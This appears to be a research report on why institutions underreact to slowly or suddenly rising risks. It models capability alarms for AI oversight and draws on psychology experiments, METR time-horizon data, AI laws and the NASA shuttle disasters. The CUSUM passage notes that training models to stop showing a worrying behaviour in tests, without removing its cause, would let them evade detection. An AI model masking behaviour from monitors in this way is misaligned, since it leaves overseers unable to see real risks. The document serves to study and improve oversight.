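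System neglect predicts that people will underreact to AI if large changes are common and tests are informative. They should also underreact more as the pace of change rises, because the same test result should then change their beliefs more than it does. A sudden jump in capabilities would not necessarily prevent this. In the experiments, the switch between urns was always complete and instantaneous, yet people who saw clear evidence of it were still too slow to believe it.

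However, the prediction depends on the quality of the tests. If AI tests are noisy, perhaps because a model's score depends heavily on the prompt, people may overreact to a single high score. Unlike the volunteers, officials also can't be told the true chance that the next model will be very different. An official who underreacts may have underestimated that chance, or may have judged it correctly but given it too little weight.

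### When the category itself moves

People's standards also depend on how often they see what they are looking for. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered money for staying consistent.

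The same thing happened with more serious judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The researchers named this effect prevalence-induced concept change. A category expands as its members become rarer and shrinks as they become more common.

People expanded their idea of blue even when blue dots became rare abruptly, so the change did not have to be gradual. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue shrank, and they rejected dots that they would once have accepted. For AI, the shrinking category is the worrying case. A safety team that investigates every evasive answer when it rarely sees a model deceive users may stop counting evasive answers as deception once outright lies become common. The dot experiments suggest that this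 could happen after a sudden increase as well as a slow one, although the experiment with an abrupt change made blue dots rarer, not more common.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, told some people after each answer whether they had been right. When targets were rare, people who got feedback became less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, while those who got none became more willing, as in the earlier experiments. The result with feedback matches a long-standing finding that people doing visual searches, such as checking luggage for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

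AI evaluators get feedback on only some of their judgments. An evaluator who thinks a model can break into a certain kind of network can test it. But an evaluator who calls a model too dangerous to release may never learn whether that was right, because the company may hold the model back or add safeguards before anyone can misuse it. Standards for that kind of judgment would be more likely to drift, as they did in the experiments without feedback.

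### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

Climate research offers evidence over years instead of minutes. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than two billion social media posts from the United States. It compared how often people in each county mentioned the weather with how unusual the week's temperature was for that place and time of year. People mentioned the weather more when temperatures were unusual, but much less so if similar temperatures had occurred there in recent years. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather mostly on what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

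The researchers also checked whether people had got used to the temperatures. Apparently they had not, because extreme temperatures still made their posts more negative even after people had stopped finding the weather worth mentioning. So people can stop treating a condition as remarkable while it still bothers them. Social media posts are an imperfect measure of this, since the people who write them are not typical of the population and someone may worry about the climate without posting about today's weather.

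A moving baseline hides slow trends much better than fast ones. If a quantity rises steadily and people compare it with how it stood some time ago, the difference they see is:

difference from "normal" = rate of change × age of the baseline

Suppose a town warms by 0.3°C a decade and its residents compare each summer with those about five years earlier. They will see a difference of only 0.15°C each year, however hot the town eventually becomes. Moore and colleagues used climate models to project this effect across the 21st century and found that temperatures would hardly ever stand out clearly from the shifting baseline, despite a large total rise.

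AI progresses so fast that people who compared it with the systems of five years earlier would miss very little of the change. A capability that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in five years. Faster gains could therefore make people more likely to notice a difference, even without a sudden jump. But people's baseline may also shift faster. Moore and colleagues found that repeated exposure makes a temperature unremarkable, and people who use AI every day get far more exposure in a month than a town gets to unusual Julys in five years. If those people come to see each new model as normal within weeks, they will compare the next one with a model only slightly less capable. No study has measured how quickly people's idea of a normal AI system changes.

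How a trend is presented also affects how serious people think it is. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed some people a chart of a warming town's average winter temperature and others a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both charts reflected the same trend, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. The effect was moderate. A randomly chosen person from the lake group would rate the impact higher than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time.

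Liu and colleagues found that a yes-or-no record of whether a lake froze each winter created an illusion of a sudden shift. A line showing temperature drifts upwards with a lot of year-to-year variation. But a lake that used to freeze nearly every winter and now rarely does seems to have changed at a particular moment, even though the warming was gradual. The stronger reaction to the freeze record came from the choice of what to display, since the researchers had not left out inconvenient years or exaggerated the trend.

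AI evaluators can also choose between reporting a score and reporting a yes-or-no result. The average score on a set of hacking tasks might rise by a few points with each model release, while a record of whether any model has broken into a realistic company network without help would change from no to yes. The yes-or-no record would probably get more attention, but a row of "no" answers wouldn't show whether the next model was close to succeeding. Liu and colleagues measured only how large an impact people perceived, so it is unclear whether a yes-or-no display would make an institution act sooner.

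## Can one alarm work for both slow and fast change?

An institution that doesn't trust its staff to notice gradual change can set a rule in advance, such as "investigate if the score passes this level". Whether one rule can catch both slow and fast changes depends mainly on what it compares each new score with. If it uses a fixed baseline, it can catch a rise of any speed, although the score will be higher by the time it catches a fast one. A rule whose baseline moves with recent scores misses every steady rise below a certain speed. Under either rule, a fast enough rise becomes dangerous before anyone can finish responding.

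A small mathematical model makes these claims exact. It is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. In the model, AI capability is a single quantity that starts at zero and rises by *r* each period.

### Adding up evidence against a fixed baseline

Suppose a monitor tests the best AI model once per period. Each reading equals the true level plus random noise with standard deviation σ, so a typical reading is off by about σ. The simplest alarm, called a Shewhart chart and used in factory quality control, sounds when a single reading passes a limit. It ignores past readings, a weakness that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. Ten readings in a row just below the limit don't set it off, although noise alone would almost never produce them.

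The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. After each reading, the monitor works out how many times more probable that reading would be if the level had risen than if it had not. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the evidence from the reading, and it is negative when the reading fits "no change" better. The monitor adds it to the total but never lets the total fall below zero:

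new total = max(0, old total + evidence from the new reading)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold *h*. Suppose σ is 1 and the monitor is meant to detect a rise in the average reading from 0 to 1. The evidence from each reading is then the reading minus 0.5, so readings of 0.2, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4 take the total to 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.2. The total keeps falling back to zero while the readings average 0, then climbs by about 0.5 a period once they average 1. Because the total can't go below zero, years of uneventful readings don't count against the evidence of a later change.

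Xie and colleagues show the procedure at work on a sudden rise of a tenth of σ, which is too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM caught the rise 60 readings after it began. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but it would also have set off a false alarm at reading 112, long before the real change at reading 500. To keep false alarms down to about one in 1,000 periods, the monitor can set *h* to the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9. The average delay after a sudden rise to a level *m* is then roughly

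delay = 2σ²*h* / *m*²

With σ = 1, a jump to a level of 1 sets off the alarm after about 14 periods.

A gradual rise provides little evidence at first and much more later. After *t* periods the level is *rt*, and the reading for that period adds *r*²*t*²/2σ² to the total on average. Over *T* periods the evidence adds up to about

*r*²*T*³ / 6σ²

The alarm sounds when this equals *h*, so

*T* = (6σ²*h* / *r*²)^(1/3)

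With σ = 1 and *h* = 6.9, a rise of 0.01 per period sets off the alarm after about 75 periods, when the level is 0.75. A rise of 0.1 per period sets it off after about 16 periods, when the level is 1.6. In general, a rise ten times faster triggers the alarm 4.6 times sooner but at 2.2 times the level. If the danger depends on the level, this alarm therefore protects better against slow change than against fast change.

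The same formulas show that a steady rise ending at a given level takes three times as long to set off the alarm as a jump straight to that level. This delay is a disadvantage, but the alarm still detects the gradual change.

The fixed baseline provides most of the protection against slow change, and adding up the evidence improves on it. A single-reading alarm with the same rate of false alarms would typically sound after about 103 periods for the slower rise and 20 for the faster one, compared with 75 and 16 for CUSUM. Allowing one false alarm per 100 periods instead of one per 1,000 would only reduce CUSUM's detection time for the slower rise from 75 periods to 65.

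These figures assume that the monitor knows how fast the level will rise once it starts. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) study an alarm that doesn't require this knowledge. It tries a range of possible speeds and uses whichever fits the recent readings best. They prove that as the permitted rate of false alarms approaches zero, the alarm's worst-case average delay approaches the theoretical minimum. They developed it partly for pandemics, where daily infections grow roughly exponentially at the start of a new wave.

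When growth is exponential, too, a faster rise sets off the alarm sooner but at a higher level. Suppose the noise is as large as the starting level and *h* is again 6.9. By Liang and colleagues' formula for exponential growth, a capability that doubles every eight months would set off the alarm in the 13th month, at about three times its starting level. One that doubles every four months would set it off in the eighth month, at four times its starting level.

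CUSUM works badly when the signal fades. If the evidence from each new reading is inversely proportional to the time since the change, the running total grows only as the logarithm of time. Liang and colleagues warn that detection is then extremely poor. An AI company could produce this fading by training its models to stop showing a worrying behaviour in tests without removing its cause.

### Comparing with the recent past

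Now suppose the monitor compares the current level with a moving average of past levels, as people seem to do with the weather. Each month the baseline moves a fraction 1/τ of the way towards the current level, where τ is the monitor's memory in months. The alarm sounds when the gap between the level and the baseline reaches θ. Leaving out noise, the gap after *t* months of steady rise is

gap = *r*τ(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

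The gap grows at first but levels off just below *r*τ, because the baseline ends up rising as fast as the capability. If *r* is no more than θ/τ, the gap never reaches θ and the alarm never sounds, however high the capability goes. With a memory τ of 12 months and a θ of 1, the slowest rise that can set off the alarm is about 0.083 a month. At 0.08 a month the gap settles at 0.96, so the alarm would stay silent even if the capability reached 100.

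Noise would occasionally push a reading over the limit, so a real alarm of this kind would sometimes sound during a slow rise. But it would sound almost as often after five years of slow progress as after a century, because the gap would be no larger. Someone who investigated would find a reading only slightly above normal, because the level treated as normal would have risen too.

Jumps can set off this alarm even when the average rate of progress is too low to trigger it. Suppose capability rises by 0.9 on the last day of each year and is otherwise flat, an average of 0.075 a month. A smooth rise at that rate would never trigger the alarm. With jumps, the gap is 0.9 after the first one. The baseline absorbs only 63% of that jump before the second one arrives. The gap then reaches 1.23 and the alarm sounds, even though the total rise over the two years is the same as with smooth progress.

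Halving the monitor's memory to six months doubles the slowest rate of change it can detect, to about 0.17 a month, so it takes faster progress to alarm people who quickly get used to each new AI model. A longer memory lets the monitor detect slower change, and a monitor whose memory never updates uses a fixed baseline.

### Acting before the danger level

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Let *H* be the level at which the capability becomes dangerous and *L* the response lag, measured in months from the alarm. A capability that rises steadily by *r* per month reaches *H* after *H*/*r* months, so the alarm has to sound at least *L* months before that.

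The table uses a danger level of 4 and a response lag of 12 months. Both alarms sound at a gap of 1, but one measures the gap from the starting level and the other from a moving average with a 12-month memory. All times are in months from the start of the rise.

| Rise per month | Danger level reached | Latest useful alarm | Fixed baseline sounds | Moving baseline sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 68 | 20 | Never |
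| 0.085 | 47 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 28 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The moving-baseline alarm leaves enough time to respond only if the rise is between about 0.09 and 0.23 a month. Just below that range, it sounds too late, and at 0.083 or less it never sounds. Above that range, it sounds promptly, but the danger arrives before the response.

The fixed-baseline alarm works at any speed up to 0.25 a month. CUSUM, with the settings used earlier and one reading a month, works only up to about 0.17, because ruling out noise takes time. No alarm helps above *H*/*L*, or about 0.33 a month, because even an institution that started responding on the first day of the rise would finish too late.

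Faster responses therefore help mainly with fast change. Cutting the lag from 12 months to six would raise the moving-baseline alarm's upper limit from 0.23 to 0.48 a month but barely change its lower limit. The alarm would still miss rises slower than 0.083 a month.

Slower responses can close the range completely. For a moving-baseline alarm, some workable rate exists only if

*L*/τ ≤ *H*/θ − 1 − ln(*H*/θ)

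With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 1.61, so the lag can't exceed about 19 months. An institution that took two years to respond would miss slow rises and respond too late to all the others. With a fixed baseline, it could respond in time to any rise of up to 0.125 a month.

An alarm with a moving baseline can also sound too late when a rise starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose capability rises by 0.08 a month, just too slowly to set off the alarm, until it is halfway to the danger level. Then the rate doubles to 0.16. The alarm sounds two months later, about ten and a half months before capability reaches the danger level, but the response takes 12 months. If the rate had been 0.16 from the beginning, the alarm would have left more than 16 months, even though capability would have reached the danger level sooner.

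### How fast AI moves and how long laws take

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the speed of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. An AI agent tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a human would need. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the AI runs, as agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

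In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. The faster rate means almost sevenfold growth a year. METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so the choice of tasks considerably affects how fast AI seems to be improving.

Legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. If time horizons doubled every 196 days throughout that period, they grew about 900-fold.

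That comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT made such models famous after its release in November 2022, and counting from then gives 44 months. The duties also applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and some companies may have complied during that year. But lawmakers chose the two-year delay between entry into force and enforcement, and at METR's faster rate, time horizons would grow 48-fold in that time.

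In the United States, three members of Congress released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the draft's biggest problem. At METR's two rates, time horizons would grow sevenfold or 18-fold in that time. Congress would also need time to pass the bill, which would add to the delay.

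A doubling time also shows how early an alarm has to sound. If a capability doubles every *d* months, the latest useful alarm level is

alarm level = danger level / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose AI became dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every 131 days, an 18-month lag would mean the alarm had to sound when AI could do tasks of about nine hours. With a two-year lag, it would have to sound at three and a half hours. Many people would find it hard to believe that the prospect of AI doing month-long tasks called for an urgent response when AI could only do half a day's work. AI companies face the same difficulty when they decide how far below a dangerous level to set their capability thresholds.

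The rate may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. If time horizons started doubling twice as fast in the example above, an alarm with an 18-month lag would have to sound at half-hour tasks, a level GPT-5 had already passed.

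Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions, but outsiders who want to check the rate have much less evidence than METR had.

### How good are the readings?

The speed of AI progress is better established than the level AI has reached. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because they could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the human times were systematically off by as much as the typical spread between people. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size would shift the estimated date on which AI crossed a given horizon by about five months in either direction.

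Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In that easier range, a modest improvement could make a model seem to leap ahead, and an alarm based on the time horizon would respond to the leap.

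The measure also has a ceiling. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An alarm that depends on such a test can fail when capability is highest, because the readings stop rising or become too noisy to interpret. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved. METR also usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it sometimes skips notable releases.

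Performance on tests may also differ greatly from performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR-style horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that AI does worse on messy tasks.

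The right measure for an alarm depends on the danger. The slower figures from real work are probably a better guide to how soon AI will take over whole jobs. Breaking into a computer system is more like METR's tasks, since it often has a clear goal and the attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked. An institution that watched only workplace performance might think it had years to respond to a hacking ability that was already close.

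### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that each institution has a single response lag, but some measures work much faster than others. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt AI development almost as soon as the act became law, while most other measures would take effect 18 months later. An institution with such a power could still act in time if the alarm came much later. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would change *r*, which the model takes as given.

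Nobody knows the danger level in advance, and it can move. Better defences raise it. If the danger level starts at 4 and rises by 0.05 a month, a capability that grows by 0.1 a month takes 80 months to reach it instead of 40. But new ways of using AI can lower it, as when someone gives an existing model better tools that let it do things it couldn't do before.

The model also tracks only one capability, while a real institution would have to watch many. If it ran 100 independent CUSUM alarms, each with one false alarm in 1,000 months, it would get a false alarm about every ten months. Raising the threshold from 6.9 to 11.5 would bring the combined rate back to one in 1,000 months, and would increase the time to detect the slower rise only from 75 periods to about 88. But the model assumes that every alarm starts a response, and in practice a few false alarms could be enough to make people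 ignore the next one.

Finally, a fixed baseline never changes in the model, but in practice it can change through normalisation of deviance. If staff raise the limit each time a reading passes it and nothing bad happens, the limit follows recent experience and the institution then has a moving baseline.

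## Why did organisations live with warnings that built up slowly?

NASA, the US space agency, originally held that no hot gas should reach the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Over the following years it relaxed that limit as damage appeared, until a seal failed on 28 January 1986 and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In 2003 the agency lost Columbia and seven more astronauts after a similar history of damage from falling foam. Staff had recorded both problems but judged each new sign acceptable, largely because the shuttle had survived the one before. The slow build-up made this easier. But NASA also explained away some sudden warnings, and repeated safe landings may have done more than the slow build-up to reduce its concern.

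### How the limit followed the damage

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments. A primary rubber O-ring and a backup behind it sealed each joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them.

Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but in a 1977 test the joint opened, which loosened the rings' grip just after ignition. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He repeated the objection in two memos, which a superior signed in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either, and the shuttle first flew in 1981 with the joint that Ray had criticised.

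| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Left it out of the readiness review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | Stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted erosion, since analysis put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
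| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings after the coldest launch so far | Called the risk acceptable, partly because of the backup ring |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it before every flight |

In 1984 NASA accepted a margin of only about 5%, and the next year engineers found erosion almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, both imposed and waived the launch constraint, a formal order to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch.

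By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times. The Commission's flight-by-flight records show erosion, escaping gas or heat effects at the seals on 14 of those flights: two of the first nine and 12 of the next 15. On seven flights the damage affected a field joint, the type that later failed on Challenger.

Part of the increase came from NASA's own safety check. Technicians tested each joint by blowing air between its rings, and from 1983 they raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Engineers at both organisations knew this, but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

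The deterioration therefore wasn't smooth, and the two shocks of 1985 got more attention than the earlier damage. After the first, Mulloy urgently asked for a review of every previous incident. The second led to the launch constraint, a briefing at NASA headquarters and a Thiokol task force. Mulloy had never imposed a constraint on the field joints. He explained that staff had been seeing erosion of primary rings for some time, whereas damage to a backup ring was "new and significant". This is a rare comparison of familiar and surprising warnings within one organisation, and the surprising one drew the stronger response, although the shuttle kept flying.

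The task force soon stalled. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. One of them, Brian Russell, had written in support of the request. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called that entry a mistake.

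### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. They chose that limit because they had no data from colder flights, even though the 53°F flight had some of the worst damage on record. So the engineers who wanted to stop the launch also based their limit on what the shuttle had already survived.

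George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, told Thiokol he was "appalled" by its recommendation not to launch, but said he wouldn't launch against its advice. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. According to the engineer Roger Boisjoly, one executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The company then withdrew its objection.

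Lund later told the Commission that he hadn't realised at the time that the usual burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but that evening its staff tried to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the risk. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had escaped past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

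The managers had compared only the flights with damage. Including the undamaged flights would have shown a link between cold and damage, because field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. Nobody had done this analysis, and Challenger took off with the joint at about 31°F. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call either, and the officials in charge of the whole shuttle programme never heard about the engineers' objection.

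### Why the damage looked acceptable

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard for the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this process its usual name, normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three kinds of signal that made the danger hard to see. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that engineers didn't expect them to recur, such as the record cold of January 1985. Others eventually became routine, because damage appeared so regularly that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as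 predicted.

NASA also depended on Congress for money and had promised frequent flights. It stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But it wouldn't give up its schedule for a long study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers relied on the booster team's own analysis, so a judgment could go through several reviews without anyone testing it again.

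Vaughan and the Commission disagree about how much wrongdoing this involved. According to the website Psych Safety, Vaughan's book concludes that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. But NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about launch constraints, and the Commission found that it hadn't. The two also differ on who knew about the erosion. Vaughan says that everyone at the agency did, while the head of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal". The warning did reach NASA headquarters in August 1985, in a detailed history that came with the conclusion that flying was safe.

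### Columbia and the falling foam

The shuttle's external fuel tank had a coat of insulating foam, and NASA originally required that no debris come off the part of the tank from which it could hit the shuttle. A light press of a thumbnail could mark the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris damaged the tiles on every flight, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of them after the first.

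NASA came to treat foam strikes on the shuttle as damage to repair between flights. It called a problem "in-family" if staff had seen it before, analysed it and believed they understood it. In 1992, after foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, one NASA office classified the damage as an "accepted flight risk" and another decided that the foam loss wasn't a safety issue. The next flight could go ahead under either decision.

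In October 2002 a shoebox-sized piece of foam broke away from a ramp on a space shuttle's fuel tank and gouged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have forced managers to resolve it, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers had used that label for every earlier loss of foam from the ramp that they knew of. This time they only asked for a study, and they let its deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which ended in the loss of Columbia.

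NASA's safety office put the chance of the ramp staying intact at 99%. The Board later found that the ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of losing foam there on at least one of the two flights was nearly one in five. Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's wing on 16 January 2003. Managers declined to request pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and it broke up on its way home.

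NASA had reacted differently in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. When debris hit Atlantis during launch, mission control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so its crew couldn't have done the same. Even so, the contrast suggests that the loss of Challenger had made NASA more alert and that the effect had worn off by 2003.

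Columbia's foam problem was severe from the start and didn't grow steadily, though the case is often presented as a second example of gradual decline. Atlantis came back with 707 damage marks in 1988, while a 1997 flight with 308 was bad enough to prompt a new investigation. Vaughan notes that NASA had planned for tile repairs as routine maintenance before the shuttle first flew, and that worried memos didn't accumulate as they had over the O-rings. Repeated survival seems to have been enough to make the danger look normal, without the danger growing gradually. If so, people could also get used to a danger that appears suddenly and then causes no harm for a few years.

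### Pressure towards the edge

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why organisations tend to move towards danger even when nobody decides to take more risk. He pictures the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes broke, beyond another the staff have too much work, and beyond the third an accident may happen. Managers try to avoid going broke and workers try to avoid overwork, and both pressures move everyday practice towards the accident boundary.

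People notice extra expense and effort every day, but they may not notice that they are near the limit of safe operation, especially when a system has several layers of protection and the failure of one has no visible effect. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises once a day and that three independent defences each fail one time in 100. All three will fail together about once in 2,700 years. If cutbacks make each defence fail one time in ten, an accident becomes likely within about three years, although most days look the same as before.

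In Rasmussen's account, the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster came from the choices of separate people who set the loading, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each was trying to do their own job efficiently, and none could easily see how their choices combined. Rasmussen warns that a wider safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt and use it up. He recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting staff practise working near it.

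Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) adds a problem of coordination. In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Written orders said that fighters should search the area before any other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had got used to flying in earlier. Snook calls this slow movement of local practice away from written procedure "practical drift". It did little harm while the helicopters and fighters worked apart. When they met, the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was still following the orders, and the slow drift led to the shootdown within minutes.

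### Do lucky escapes make people bolder?

Every damaged seal that held was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager whose mission narrowly escaped failure about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

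Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, everyone received the same data on past failures, but half also read a paragraph about near misses. That half was more likely to choose the riskier option. The researchers suggest that the near misses made the danger feel smaller, regardless of the odds people calculated.

Some extra confidence after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that seal damage destroys one in 10 or one in 100 of the flights on which it occurs, an average risk of 5.5%. After 14 damaged flights return safely, the probability of the higher rate falls to 21%, and the risk on the next such flight falls to 2.9%. But that is still about one in 35, which few people would accept for a crewed flight. The calculation also assumes that the next flight will be like the others, which wasn't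 true of a launch at 31°F, and it ignores that the damage was getting worse.

The way people see a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw the event as a disaster that didn't happen, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for choices about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. Outside the laboratory, near misses don't always make people complacent. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study that found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina when Hurricane Fran approached in 1996, even though Hurricane Bertha had turned away and hit North Carolina earlier that year.

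These experiments are stronger evidence than the penny-jar study, which tested whether people judge fast and slow changes differently. But they compare people who know of a near miss with people who don't, and don't address how quickly the danger had grown. They suggest that if a model exceeds a safety limit without causing harm, an AI company could take the next breach less seriously.

### When problems come too fast

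Rasmussen thought rapid change was dangerous, as well as slow drift. By the 1990s, technology in transport and manufacturing was changing much faster than the way companies managed it, and the law was changing even more slowly. He cites an estimate that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. One response in the United States was a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, which lawmakers didn't have to rewrite for each new machine.

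Rudolph and Repenning's *Disaster Dynamics* (2002) presents a mathematical model of a different problem with speed, in which an organisation collapses under many interruptions, none of which has to be new or serious. A moderate number of unresolved problems makes people work harder, but beyond a certain point stress slows them down. Unresolved problems then pile up, which adds to the stress and slows people further. Rudolph and Repenning drew on the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets in Tenerife, where diverted flights, fog and limits on crew hours had added up.

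A simplified version with invented numbers shows how timing can matter when the total is the same. Suppose a team with *n* unresolved problems can clear

*n*(10 − *n*) / 5

of them a day. It works fastest with five problems in the pile, when it clears five a day, and with ten it can't clear any. If four new problems arrive each day, the pile settles at about 2.8. Now suppose five extra problems arrive at once. The pile jumps to 7.8, the team's speed falls to about 3.5 a day, and the backlog grows until work stops. If the same five had arrived over ten days, the pile would have stayed below 3.5 and then returned to normal.

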